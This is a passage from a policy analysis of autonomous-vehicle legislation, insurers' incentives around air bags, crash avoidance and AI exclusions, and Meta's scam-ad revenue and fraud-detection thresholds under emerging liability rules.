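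The stakes for drivers are clearer in Washington, D.C., where council member Charles Allen published a revised robotaxi bill in November 2026. It would give rideshare drivers the right to organise and bargain collectively, and for the first three years it would spend a quarter of the remaining revenue from robotaxi fees on retraining drivers who lose their work. It also contains most of what the lawyers wanted in Maryland. The operator would legally be the driver, and companies couldn't force customers into arbitration. If the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, the law would presume that it was in control. Rogers (2026) describes these terms in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* and calls the bill the most comprehensive framework yet from any American city or state.

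The bill's limit on fleet size sacrifices more safety than its liability rules do. It allows 200 cars per operator and 800 citywide, and raising it would take a new law. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year and matched Waymo's results elsewhere, a full fleet of 800 would prevent roughly 110 reportable crashes a year, and twice as many cars would prevent about twice as many. A city may reasonably accept more crashes while it learns how the cars behave, but the cap also protects drivers' jobs, and voters should know that they are accepting more crashes for both reasons. Rogers expects no paid service before 2028 even if the council passes the bill this year.

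Concern about trucking jobs has shaped the federal bills from the start. After the House left trucks out of its bill in 2017, Senate staff added the word "passenger" throughout their 2018 draft to reassure truckers' unions. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that by 2026 driverless trucks were moving from testing into service and meeting public wariness and lawsuits.

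The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, told senators in February that automation had "devastatingly failed" in real situations. It asked for mandatory transparency from manufacturers, protection against hacking, and separate rules for trucks and cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). Its members would compete with driverless trucks, so they have a strong reason to exaggerate the dangers. But the request for separate rules is sound, since robotaxi results from city streets are weak evidence of how a loaded lorry would perform on a motorway.

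A different House committee gave them much of that in May, when it voted 62 to 2 for a truck framework as part of a highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. Manufacturers would have to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would still have to ride in trucks that carry hazardous materials and in vehicles that mainly carry children. Time spent supervising a truck remotely would count as driving time, and unions would sit on the committee that recommends further rules (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

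The contrast with the car bill is surprising, because the unions had fought hardest over trucking. Part of the reason must be that the truck bill gave labour specific protections. It also took less power from the states, since federal law already overrides state law on commercial truck safety.

### What the insurers wanted

When crashes fall, insurers' profits can rise or fall, depending on how quickly premiums drop. Their trade associations didn't oppose self-driving cars as such. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association told the subcommittee in January that it opposed the SELF DRIVE draft "as currently written", while the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) hoped to work with the sponsors. Both worried that the preemption clause, which didn't mention insurance, was broad enough to override state insurance requirements, according to Claims Journal's *Thumbs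 Down on SELF DRIVE Act as Written, Says Industry Trades*.

Insurers also wanted access to data from the vehicles. Their interest is partly commercial, because a manufacturer that keeps crash data to itself has the advantage in any dispute over fault and could price its own insurance better than an outsider. But an insurer also can't settle a claim fairly without knowing what the software did. NAMIC told the Senate that states should keep their authority over liability, because a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver will probably involve several insurance policies and hard questions of fact.

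The insurers' other positions make it hard to argue that they want more crashes. At the same hearing, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association listed bills it supported, including one that would require companies to report on the safety of self-driving cars and one that would update standards for crash-avoidance technology.

### Where the bill stands

The subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act on 10 February by 12 votes to 11, with every Democrat against. Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, but said she still expected a bipartisan law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). When the full committee later took up car safety, Latta withdrew an amendment on self-driving cars after the committee's leaders from both parties promised to act over the summer, Legis1 reports. By mid-June the two parties on the committee still had not reached an agreement.

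Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the law that funds highways. Wilson (2026) reports in *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* that Congress instead extended the old highway law to 11 December. The full House never voted on the BUILD Act, and Davis (2026), writing in November in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote was unlikely before the new Congress, when any bill that hasn't become law lapses.

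Democrats take over the House in January. Rick Larsen, who is expected to chair the transport committee, wants to start negotiations from the BUILD Act, which already contains the truck framework. The car bill has no such head start. Its sponsors will need Democratic votes, as Thune did in 2018, and disputes over arbitration and preemption remain unresolved.

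## Do insurers gain or lose when risks fall?

Car insurers depend on crashes, as body shops do, because few people would buy car insurance if nobody crashed. Yet American car insurers sued their government to bring back a rule on air bags, and they still fund research into preventing crashes. Preventing crashes need not reduce their profits, because an insurer's profit in any one year depends less on how much harm occurs than on whether the harm is higher or lower than it expected when it set its prices.

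### How a fall in claims changes profit

An insurer sets its premium to cover the claims it expects, its running costs and a profit. If running costs and profit each take a fixed share of the premium, then:

**P = L / (1 − e − π)**

P is the premium, L is the expected claims per policy, e is the share of the premium spent on expenses such as salaries and commissions, and π is the share kept as profit. With L = $1,000, e = 0.25 and π = 0.05, the premium is about $1,429.

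| What happens | Claims | Premium | Expenses | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims match the forecast | $1,000 | $1,429 | $357 | $71 |
| Claims fall before prices change | $800 | $1,429 | $357 | $271 |
| Claims rise before prices change | $1,200 | $1,429 | $357 | −$129 |
| Claims halve and prices follow | $500 | $714 | $179 | $36 |

In the second row, the insurer keeps the whole $200 it saves when customers' losses fall. This lasts until competitors cut their prices or a state regulator objects to the insurer's old prices. In the last row, the insurer's size and its profit per policy have both halved.

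The short-run gain can outweigh the long-run loss if the insurer takes long enough to lower its premiums. If claims halved overnight and the insurer took a year to do so, it would earn an extra $500 per policy that year and about $36 less in every later year. Discounted at 7%, those later losses total about $510, so the gain from a one-year delay nearly offsets them. But safer cars replace older ones gradually, and competitors will also see claims falling, so the actual windfall is likely to be smaller.

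Insurers' profits can change quickly. Verisk, which supplies data to the industry, estimated with a trade association that American property and casualty insurers took in $31.7 billion more than they spent on claims and expenses in the first half of 2026, up from $11.6 billion a year earlier. Storms and price rises can cause swings like this as easily as safer cars can, so the increase is weak evidence of greater safety.

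Insurers' long-run loss could be large. *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the bank's forecast that the cost of insurance will fall from about $0.50 a mile in 2025 to $0.23 in 2040. At a 5% profit share, an insurer would earn 1.2 cents a mile instead of 2.5, and would need to insure more than twice as many miles to make the same profit. Insurers could turn to product liability and cyber cover, where the bank expects demand to grow, but they would be selling it to carmakers and fleet operators, and a company with thousands of cars can bargain harder than a family.

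Insurers should object much less to a technology that makes claims rarer than to one that makes the policy unnecessary. Drivers still need insurance after they buy a car with air bags, but a homeowner whose lender accepts an automated title check no longer buys the lender's policy. This difference helps explain why car insurers campaigned for air bags while title insurers fought the pilot of automated title checks.

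### The campaign for air bags

By 1981 only about 11% of American motorists wore seat belts. Federal officials had wanted "passive restraints" since 1969. These were air bags or belts that closed automatically, which would protect people who did nothing. Most insurers were slow to take an interest. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), Allstate was the only car insurer to comment on the government's proposal in 1970. Albaum was an officer of an insurer that supported air bags, and he sat on the board of the institute that backed the book, so he had no obvious reason to understate the industry's early interest.

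In 1977 the US government ordered passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in all new cars by the 1984 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled the order in October 1981, under President Reagan. It reasoned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars and that owners could easily detach most of these belts for good, so a rule costing about $1 billion a year might achieve very little. State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers sued.

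The insurers that sued in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Circuit, 1982) wanted to restore a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, which would eventually shrink their industry. The decision cites NHTSA's estimate that raising seat belt use from 11% to 60% would save $4.3 billion a year in various premiums. If insurers kept 5% of premiums as profit, their profits would fall by about $215 million a year once prices had adjusted.

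The association gave its reasons in a paper printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Credits for Installation of Airbags in Automobiles* (1982). It said it had a "strong economic interest" in the rule because claims were rising. One member's average injury claim had grown by about 30% since 1977, and the government had warned that road deaths could climb from about 52,000 a year to 70,000 by 1990 as Americans bought smaller cars. The insurers feared that customers would no longer be able to afford their product, which is the situation in the third row of the table. Air bags could help prevent this.

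The association added that its interest "parallels exactly the public interest". That was nearly true for air bags. In general, though, an insurer benefits when claims fall below its forecast, while the public benefits from fewer injuries, forecast or not.

Albaum's account of State Farm's decision to sue is better evidence of motive than testimony written for senators, though it rests on interviews given about ten years later. Allstate had led the industry on air bags, but its chairman did not want to lead an attack on the Reagan administration. State Farm was less committed to air bags, but its general counsel, Don McHugh, persuaded the chief executive to sue by arguing that the rule would save lives and save State Farm money.

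NHTSA told the court that State Farm refused to offer discounts on cars with passive restraints until it had seen their effect on claims, and argued that the company was therefore as unsure of the benefits as the agency was. State Farm replied that it expected losses to fall but could not say by how much. That was a reasonable answer, but waiting was also profitable, since an insurer keeps any savings on claims until it cuts its prices. Other insurers did offer discounts.

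Discounts alone would probably not have put air bags in most cars, because the bags were cheap only in bulk and somebody had to guarantee the volume. Air bag manufacturers told the Senate that a system would cost a buyer $1,100 if carmakers installed 10,000 a year and $185 if they installed two million.

In June 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, White (1983) asked why the agency had not even considered requiring air bags if detachable belts were the problem. White also wrote, in a passage that Albaum reproduces, that carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" on the air bag. The Court sent the question back to the agency without ordering anyone to install air bags. In 1984 the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required automatic protection unless enough states passed seat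 belt laws by April 1989. Roos, writing for History.com, calls this a gift to the carmakers, who lobbied hard for the state laws. By the early 1990s drivers' air bags had become a selling point, and the carmakers stopped resisting.

Carmakers were right about one of their objections: in 1970 General Motors listed a child sitting too close to the bag as an unsolved problem. When passenger air bags spread in the 1990s, they injured and killed some children and small adults. Carmakers then joined insurers and other safety groups in urging parents to put children in the back seat and in developing standards for gentler bags. The danger was a reason to design the bags better, and manufacturers might have found it sooner with more bags on the road. But insurers and their allies had been too ready to treat the technology as finished.

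### The institute that insurers pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supplied much of the evidence for air bags. Its president, William Haddon, had been the first head of the federal agency that set car safety standards. At the 1982 hearing, Haddon showed senators crash-test films but declined to comment on the bill before them because the institute was "not a lobbying organization". The insurers' association did the lobbying. Haddon still influenced policy. Albaum credits him with convincing State Farm's own safety specialists.

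No single insurer would gain much from paying for such research, because its rivals could use the results. Similarly, a carmaker can't easily charge for a headlight that doesn't dazzle oncoming drivers, because the benefit goes to people who bought other cars. Insurers as a group cover both drivers, so they have a reason to fund the research together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that buyers have more reason to trust a safety rating from insurers than one from a company selling the car. It also calls this kind of cooperation the exception among insurers.

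The institute now studies crash-avoidance systems, such as automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (Moore, August 2026) compares insurance claims for otherwise identical cars from the 2017 to 2022 model years, with and without a bundle of these features.

| Type of cover | Number of claims | Average cost of a claim | Total cost |
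|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the policyholder's own car | About 10% lower | About 10% higher | About 5% lower |
| Damage the policyholder does to other vehicles | Almost 40% lower | About 15% higher | Almost 30% lower |

The figures in the first row don't multiply out exactly, presumably because of rounding. Sensors are expensive to replace and recalibrate, which makes equipped cars cost more to repair. Sensor costs can't explain the second row, because drivers with automatic brakes are no more likely than others to hit cars that have them. Moore's explanation is that the systems mostly prevent minor bumps, so the remaining crashes are worse on average. An insurer's costs can therefore fall even as the average repair becomes more expensive.

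If total claims fell by 30% from $1,000 a policy, the insurer in the table would make about $371 a policy before repricing and $50 afterwards. The institute's comparisons probably make repricing happen sooner, because any insurer that knows which cars cause fewer claims can cut its price to attract their owners.

### Leaving AI out of the policy

Insurers have responded very differently to harms that AI itself causes. Most older business policies did not mention AI, so insurers and customers were unsure whether the policies covered, say, a chatbot's false statement about a competitor. In December 2025, Riedenstein reported in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit what they would pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. As an example of what they feared, she cited Wolf River Electric,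 a solar installer that blamed false statements in Google's AI search summaries for $24m in lost sales and sued for $110m.

Verisk's forms business, the Insurance Services Office, writes standard policy wording that many insurers adopt, and its AI exclusions became available in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes their definition of generative AI, which covers any trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that the exclusion for general liability policies removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of, or attributable to" such systems. A lawyer could argue that this wording applies to many ordinary accidents.

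Insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings for AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The count comes from a marketplace that sells insurance, and it covers filings rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

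An insurer may exclude AI because the claims are hard to forecast, even if it doesn't expect AI to cause more harm than people do. In the table above, claims only 7% higher than forecast wipe out the profit, and nobody has decades of AI claims to base a forecast on.

Shared failures are a bigger problem. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim this year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer should expect about 100 claims and will rarely see more than 130. If they all use the same AI model and one fault would hit them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, about 70 times the premiums it collected that year. Expected claims are the same in both cases, but an ordinary insurer can cover only the first.

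John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his warning is sound because so much business software now contains AI. Some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

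A few newer policies depend on testing. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced cover for claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Riedenstein expects the fear of losing cover to push companies towards this kind of testing, and cites cyber insurance, where insurers' worries helped to make multi-factor authentication standard. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because an insurer can easily specify a login check and confirm in minutes that a client has one, while testing an AI agent that can take thousands of different actions is much harder.

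### When an insurer can act as a regulator

People tend to take less care when someone else pays for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging risky clients more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs the benefits of these efforts against the harm from moral hazard and concludes that insurers can help most where other incentives to be careful are weakest, especially in rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders.

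A firm that could cause more damage than it could pay for has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a frontier developer has $10 billion in assets and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $50 million but the developer only $5 million, so the developer won't buy it. If the law required insurance for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charged for the expected harm, the safeguard would cut the premium by $50 million and the developer would want it.

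The amount of cover matters a great deal. If the law required only $1 billion, the insurer would cover losses that the developer could have paid itself. The developer would have no stronger incentive to prevent the other $99 billion in losses, and it would have slightly less to lose.

A real insurer might also be unable to calculate the premium. American government schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge roughly flat rates, which don't reward companies for being careful, though the schemes did lead private insurers to sell more cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers can use tools other than prices, such as writing safety codes, paying for research or refusing to insure a developer that skips a test, and that they don't care which of their clients wins the most customers. It therefore predicts that insurers will secure a minimum level of safety, but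 not necessarily the ideal one. This seems right, but an insurer that can't estimate a risk will also struggle to know which safeguards reduce it.

Weak liability also limits insurers. They care only about harms their clients may have to pay for, so if nobody can sue over an AI system's effect on an election, no liability insurer will charge for it. Insurers have sometimes helped clients avoid liability by hiding information, because a claim that fails in court costs the insurer nothing. The paper therefore favors rules under which a developer pays whether or not anybody proves fault, since hiding information would then help less. Insurance also can't deal with people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, since they can't insure against their own crimes.

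Competition between insurers can weaken standards too. If a strict insurer spends an extra $50 per policy on inspections, its premium in the earlier example rises from $1,429 to $1,500. Unless the inspections cut claims by at least $50 per policy, a rival that skips them will take its customers. If the insured risk is a rare catastrophe, the rival may look like the better business for many years.

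The paper's solution is a narrow legal requirement for developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. It would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the only company they insure, because that company would be paying premiums to itself. Joint ownership would give each developer a reason to worry about the others' safety, since all of them would pay for one member's accident. But the developers would also control the insurer that is supposed to inspect them, so the insurer would need independent inspectors and a regulator that could see their reports.

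Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and could gain from a legal requirement to buy cover. Trout states that the company did not fund the research, and the argument about assets and damage holds whoever makes it. The company's interest matters more for the later question of when to drop the requirement. An insurer wants accidents to be rare and predictable, but it also wants people to keep buying policies, so it should not decide when they no longer need cover.

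## What does an advertising platform do when its own fraud detector costs it revenue?

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has much less reason to want fewer scam ads than insurers have to want fewer crashes. Insurers pay when their customers crash, but scammers pay Meta to show their ads, and the victims or their banks bear the losses. Meta also runs the AI that looks for scammers among its advertisers, and it loses the revenue from each one it bans. In this section, "safer AI" means that detector, which prevents an existing harm.

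In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz began publishing stories based on four years of internal Meta documents about this conflict. In the documents, employees recorded how much fraud earned, how much stopping it would cost and how much the fines might be. The phone carriers left no comparable record about kill switches. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the series, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

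### The sums inside Meta

| What Meta's staff estimated | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods | $16bn, or 10.1% of the total |
| Yearly revenue from scam ads with clear signs of fraud | About $7bn |
| Penalties that Meta expected for scam ads | Up to $1bn |
| Cost of verifying every advertiser's identity | About $2bn, plus up to 4.8% of revenue |
| Revenue that one enforcement team could sacrifice in the first half of 2025 | 0.15%, or about $135m |
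| Cost if Europe and Britain made Meta liable for victims' losses | Up to $9.3bn |

In November 2024, Meta staff concluded that the $3.5bn the company earned every six months from the scam ads with the most legal risk almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. In the resistance formula, the expected legal and reputational cost, E, was small next to a single year's income. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them.

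Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed much of this. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said a later figure was lower but would not give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that Meta does not wait for regulators to force it to act.

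His first point is plausible, since the estimate also covered illegal gambling and banned medical products. That objection applies less to the $7bn, which covers only ads with clear signs of fraud. The fall in reports is weaker evidence, since people also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. The manager in charge told colleagues "We have specific revenue guardrails", which makes the 0.15% sound more like a limit than a forecast.

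The $135m limit was less than 4% of the $3.5bn that the riskiest scam ads brought in over six months, and it also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Yet Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction nearly 19 times as large as the limit.

Meta sells ad space by auction, so when it bans a swindler, the next bidder can take the slot. If the swindler would have paid $12 and the next bidder pays $10, the ban costs Meta $2. The revenue Meta would lose by banning swindlers is therefore smaller than $16bn, and perhaps much smaller. The nearest available figure is the 4.8% of revenue that staff thought Meta might lose by blocking unverified advertisers, which would have been $7.9bn in 2024. That was the top of their range, and it includes revenue from honest businesses that would not bother to verify.

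### What a 95% threshold implies

Meta's systems estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud and banned the advertiser only when it reached 95%. Suppose the probabilities are accurate and the platform bans an advertiser whenever it expects to gain by doing so. Let p be the probability of fraud, F what the platform loses by keeping a fraudster, and H what it loses by banning an honest advertiser. The platform should then ban when:

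**p × F > (1 − p) × H**

Suppose wrongly banning an honest advertiser does harm H, and keeping a fraudster does harm F. Banning an advertiser and keeping it do equal expected harm when the probability that it is a fraudster is p = H / (H + F). If the platform's threshold for banning is 0.95, the rule implies that wrongly banning one honest advertiser does 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as much harm as keeping one fraudster.

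Suppose a platform has 100 advertisers, each with a 90% chance of being a fraudster. Banning a fraudster saves the platform $100, and banning an honest firm costs it $1,900. Banning all 100 would save $9,000 on about 90 fraudsters but cost $19,000 on about 10 honest firms, so the platform keeps them all.

F is small partly because the fraudster is a customer. Suppose that keeping one costs the platform $400 in annoyed users and expected fines, but brings in $300 from ads. A law that merely made the platform hand over the $300 would raise F to $400 and lower the threshold to 83%. Making the platform repay victims lowers it further, even if the platform keeps the ad money:

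| Repaid to victims for each fraudster kept | F | Platform bans above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | 95% |
| $500 | $600 | 76% |
| $1,800 | $1,900 | 50% |
| $5,600 | $5,700 | 25% |
| $17,000 | $17,100 | 10% |

The last row shows the best argument against full liability. Nine out of ten advertisers just above a 10% threshold are honest. When the platform bans them, it loses their business, but it doesn't bear the losses of a bakery that can no longer reach its customers. A law that made platforms pay for every fraud but not for wrongful bans would lead them to shut out too many small businesses.

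The platform could also verify suspected advertisers instead of banning them. Meta consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google and learned that each check would cost at least $20. Checking the 100 suspects would cost about $2,000, far less than keeping or banning them. Swindlers can forge documents, but the check doesn't have to be perfect. The result also depends on how much money is at stake. If an honest advertiser were worth only $200 to the platform, a 95% threshold would imply that F was about $10.50, and a $20 check would not pay for itself until the platform had to repay somebody.

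Meta's fraud detector could be only as good as its definition of a scam. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's written policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and bogus job offers, which a detector built around those policies would presumably rate as low risk.

Meta also tolerated more violations from advertisers who spent more. A small advertiser could collect eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts passed 500 strikes and stayed active. The formula predicts this because a larger account has a larger H. But a larger fraudulent account also reaches more victims.

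### Charging suspects more

For suspected fraudsters whom its systems rated less than 95% certain to be committing fraud, Meta introduced what staff called "penalty bids". It charged them more to win ad auctions, aiming to drive fraud off the platform through higher prices without banning anyone. For example, a suspect might have bought 100 ads at $10 each. If the penalty raises the price by 25% and the suspect buys 70, users see 30% fewer of the ads, but Meta's income falls only 12.5%, from $1,000 to $875.

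Stone said that tests after the change found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which fits this pattern and suggests the penalties did some good. But a penalty works like a tax on suspected fraud that the platform collects, and none of it goes to the people who lose money. Honest advertisers who come under suspicion also pay more. Meta raised prices for Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, after finding that more than half of Tengze's ads broke its rules on deception. Meta later cut ties with Tengze, and Reuters found that the company's registered headquarters did not exist.

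### Two places where Meta enforced harder

Meta received $18.4bn from advertisers in China in 2024, mostly from businesses selling to people in other countries. Staff calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned ads. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta asked the team to pause after what one document described as a "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

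Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg did. But the rise and fall show that Meta could halve the problem within months, which is evidence against the idea that swindlers are too clever to stop. In May 2025, when staff found that protected accounts of Chinese ad agencies accounted for most of a new surge, a colleague said that Meta would not punish the agencies because "the revenue impact is too high".

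About 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342m a year, broke the company's rules on deception or banned goods. In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers, and Meta asked for more time. In 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

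Taiwan's digital ministry says that its stricter rules cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. The ministry also scans Meta's platform with its own AI and takes reports from the public, so the drop can't all be credited to verification. Meta found in tests that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that require it.

Some of that fraud moved to other countries. When Taiwan's verification rule blocked an advertiser, Meta's system showed the advertiser's ads more often elsewhere, so Meta recovered much of the revenue and people there bore the losses. Staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless Meta enforced it worldwide. They estimated that Meta could introduce it in any country in under six weeks.

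Meta instead wrote a "playbook" for delaying mandatory verification. It advised staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme, ask for time to let it work, and seek another extension if a mandate came anyway. In Japan, staff found out which words officials searched for in Meta's public ad library, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the scams that came up. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from the platform. But it meant that the ads officials saw contained fewer scams than the rest, and Japan did not impose verification.

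### Who repays the victim?

Under a British rule that began in October 2024, banks must usually reimburse customers who were tricked into sending money to scammers. The sending and receiving banks split the reimbursement equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it a few weeks before the rule began, after payment firms objected to the cost. The platform where the scammer found the victim pays nothing. Reuters reports that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of payment scam losses in 2023.

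Banks first resisted reimbursing victims, then looked for someone to share the cost. Within weeks of the British rule taking effect, the payments company Revolut publicly called on Meta to help reimburse victims, arguing that platforms have no incentive to act if they pay none of the cost. Meta had just announced a scheme to share fraud data with British banks, but Revolut thought this was far from enough. A bank loses nothing by asking, and one that repays £1m a year would save £500,000 if platforms paid half.

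The banks' argument is self-interested and largely right. A platform sees the ad before any money moves, when banning it costs little. But splitting the bill evenly also halves what a bank saves by stopping a suspicious transfer, so a good rule leaves each firm with enough of the loss to give it a reason to prevent fraud. Dividing the loss fairly is also difficult. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) describes a report that recommended technology companies share British reimbursement costs but acknowledged that enabling a fraud differs from carrying one out. The same problem arises when an app store takes a cut from an abusive AI app.

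Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, lets the government place banks, telephone companies and digital platforms under one set of duties to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. A firm that breaks them can face fines of around A$50m, and victims can seek compensation from it, but no firm owes them an automatic refund. Australian banks had opposed the British model and wanted platforms to share the responsibility, and the law gave them most of what they wanted. It is harder on victims than the British model because they may have to show which firm was careless. But unlike a refund rule, it can make a platform's liability depend on whether it was reasonable to keep an advertiser that its own system rated 90% likely to be a fraudster.

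In October 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a Polish bank that had refused to refund about €700 to a customer who had typed her login details into a fake website. In *Payment services* (2026), the court said a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it must prove the negligence.

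A new payment regulation will make banks pay in more cases and let them pass some of the cost on. European Parliament's *Payment services deal* sets out the chain:

1. A swindler impersonates a customer's bank and persuades the customer to approve a payment.
2. The bank refunds the full amount if the customer has told both the bank and the police.
3. If an online platform knew about the fraudulent content, because someone had informed it, and failed to remove it, the platform must repay the bank.

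René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for Parliament, called the third step a win. The leaked documents helped the regulation politically. Renew Europe (2025), a group in the Parliament, cited Meta's 10% projection when it presented the deal three weeks after the first Reuters story. It did not mention that the figure also covered banned goods.

The platform's obligation to repay banks is narrow. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the refund covers swindlers who pose as the customer's own bank, but not those who pose as a relative, a courier or an investment adviser. A victim of a fake investment ad will often get no refund, in which case the platform has no bank to repay.

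The duty also starts only when someone informs the platform. In the threshold calculation, F rises for ads that a bank or user has reported and stays at $100 for all others. Meta therefore has a reason to act quickly on reports, and banks have a reason to send more, but Meta has little reason to lower its 95% threshold for ads its own detector finds. An easy reporting button may even cost Meta money, because more reports would raise F for more ads. Another provision looks more useful because it applies before anyone loses money. It requires advertisers of financial services to show large platforms that they are allowed to sell those services.

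The regulation is not law yet. The 27 EU governments approved the text unanimously on 29 October 2026 (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so platforms won't owe banks anything under it until the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

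### Lawsuits and changed conduct in 2026

American law has protected platforms more than European law has. Meta relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam ads, disputes that this immunity covers them (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In September Meta asked a court to dismiss a scam-ad suit, arguing that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). That is a fair reading of almost any terms of service, but the complaints are mostly about ads that Meta had reason to suspect, not about its failure to catch every scam.

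Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May, alleging that it "knowingly facilitates and profits from billions of scam advertisements", and asked for penalties and restitution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sued by California County Over ‘Scam’ Advertisements* (2026). On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It alleges that Meta helped to create and refine the ads and used its data on account holders to target the people most likely to respond, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. These suits draw heavily on the Reuters reporting, so they are not independent evidence for it.

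The allegation that Meta helps create ads matters because Section 230 protects platforms from liability only for other people's content. When Horwitz bought test ads that promised an impossible 10% weekly return, Meta's AI offered to rewrite them and suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Three users make the same allegation about cryptocurrency scams in a class action (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). Since 30 October, Meta's terms have made advertisers solely responsible for its AI's edits (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). Those terms may help Meta against a real company, but they do little about a swindler with a false name, and the victim never agreed to them.

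The largest threat came on 3 December, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk and for giving users poor tools to report them. Its proposed remedies include verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still reply before any decision.

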